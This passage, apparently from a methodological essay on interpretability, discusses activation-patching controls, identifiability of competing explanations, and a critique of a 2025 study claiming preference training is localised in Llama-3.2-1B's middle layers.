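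The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained model gives a clearly stronger result. With twenty random copies, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, just below 5%. A researcher can also test a narrower alternative by randomising only one block or rotating the states at the layer being studied.

Repeating a layer sweep on a randomly initialized copy of the model would separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. The fixed ends of a whole-stream patching curve would appear even in an untrained network, so only the shape in between can be evidence about training. This control can't replace the others, though, because a trained model may have learned many things besides the mechanism under study.

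### Several explanations for the same patches

More data and better controls don't help distinguish two explanations that predict the same result for every intervention in the experiment. Suppose that patching the layer-15 state from the Louvre run changes "Rome" to "Paris". The state may hold the landmark's city, or it may hold the country, with later layers supplying the capital. If every landmark in the experiment is in a capital city, both explanations predict the same results, however many such prompts the researcher adds.

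A researcher can distinguish the two explanations by patching the Leaning Tower of Pisa's state into the Louvre run. The first explanation predicts "Pisa" and the second predicts "Rome". To find such a case, the researcher has to think of the rival explanation first.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a question identifiable if the planned observations and interventions single out one explanation among those under consideration. It distinguishes two reasons a question may not be identifiable. Underspecification, where many explanations fit the same data, mainly affects methods that predict something from internal states, such as probes. The paper suggests allowing only simpler explanations in that case. Overdetermination, the problem of the two rock-throwers, mainly affects ablations and patches. More varied interventions can help with overdetermination, but leaving out difficult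 ones can never make the answer more certain.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always narrow the options to one. The paper cites exhaustive studies of toy networks in which many incompatible explanations fitted the same behaviour, and it notes that many circuits can remain even after a researcher selects for both accuracy and small size. In such cases, it recommends reporting every explanation that fits. For a layer sweep, a researcher could write that the state after layer 15 determines the answer and contains either the city or the country, without choosing between them.

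### Is preference training localised in the middle layers?

A small 2025 experiment shows how quickly a result about one layer can become a claim about mechanism. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its instruction-tuned version. He used 80 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one response to the other. He copied the tuned model's hidden states into the base model one layer at a time and measured the change in

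log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

He reports that the middle layers raised this difference while early and late layers had little effect, and concludes that a middle layer acts as a bottleneck for alignment.

The experiment supports the claim that changing these states changes the output. Random noise and replacing a state with itself both had effects near zero. But the measure sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so a few long responses could dominate an average over 80 pairs.

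It is less clear that the states carry information about human preferences. States recorded while the tuned model processed the preferred response raised the difference, and states from the rejected response lowered it. Chaudhury interprets this as a directed reward signal. But a state recorded during a response also contains information about its words, which could make those words more probable in the base model. States from the base model's run on the preferred response would be a useful control. Instruction tuning also changed other things about the model, such as its style and format.

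It is also uncertain whether a model uses these states in the same way on natural inputs, because the patch gives the base model's later layers states from a different model. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream, as the description suggests, copying the state after the last layer should almost reproduce the tuned model's own preference. A small effect there would mean that tuning changed the preference only a little on these pairs, and that patching the middle layers changed it more than tuning did. The peak would then be more likely to come from combining the two models than from a mechanism inside either one.

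The evidence that the computation happens in the middle layers is even weaker. Patching in the reverse direction, from the base model into the tuned one, had little effect. Chaudhury interprets this as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction. The result more directly suggests that the tuned model can do without the middle-layer states that tuning produced, which is evidence against a bottleneck.

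The paper's regression doesn't help explain the mechanism. It predicts the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' states at each layer, using LASSO, which sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so larger distances at that layer went with smaller gains. LASSO also tends to keep just one of several closely related predictors, and distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be related.

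Chaudhury also reports that four components of the layer-9 state reproduced the full effect (161.6 against 160.3), and concludes that alignment is low-dimensional. These components hold about 15% of the variance according to the text, but the table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. If 0.986 is the share of variance they hold, the patch copied nearly the whole state, and the same effect would be expected. Chaudhury acknowledges that one pair of models and a small sample limit the conclusions. He did not test whether layer 8 or 9 would be a good place to edit the model, and given Hase and colleagues' results, a peak in a patching curve is no reason to assume that either would be.

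### What a missing effect shows

A null result supports only a narrow conclusion, as a positive result does. If patching layer 15 leaves the answer unchanged, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect that matters, then this replacement at this position doesn't move this measure on these prompts. The layer may still matter, because later components may have compensated, another layer may supply the same information, or the two prompts may have had the same content at that position. A patch in the opposite direction may still have a full effect.

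A null result is more informative when there is a positive result it should match. The whole layer-8 MLP state had almost no effect on the sentences about names. That would mean little by itself, but it was evidence against the optimised direction because that direction was supposed to be part of the same state.

A researcher can find out what a test would miss by applying it to a model with a known effect. Liu and Chen also looked for hidden pathways in the four unaltered models. With ordinary patching, average differences and DAS, at most 0.8% of the successes depended heavily on later neurons outside their natural range. In the altered models, the same check caught 80 to 94% of the false successes that used the more visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within range. The low rate in unaltered models is therefore good evidence against the more visible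 pathways on these tasks, but almost no evidence against pathways that keep every neuron within range.

In unaltered Qwen2.5-7B, the check found that about 30% of DAS's successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on out-of-range neurons when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would ordinarily use and from one or four of the main directions of variation. They call these successes candidates for a wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unaltered model and holding neurons in range can itself cause other components to respond.
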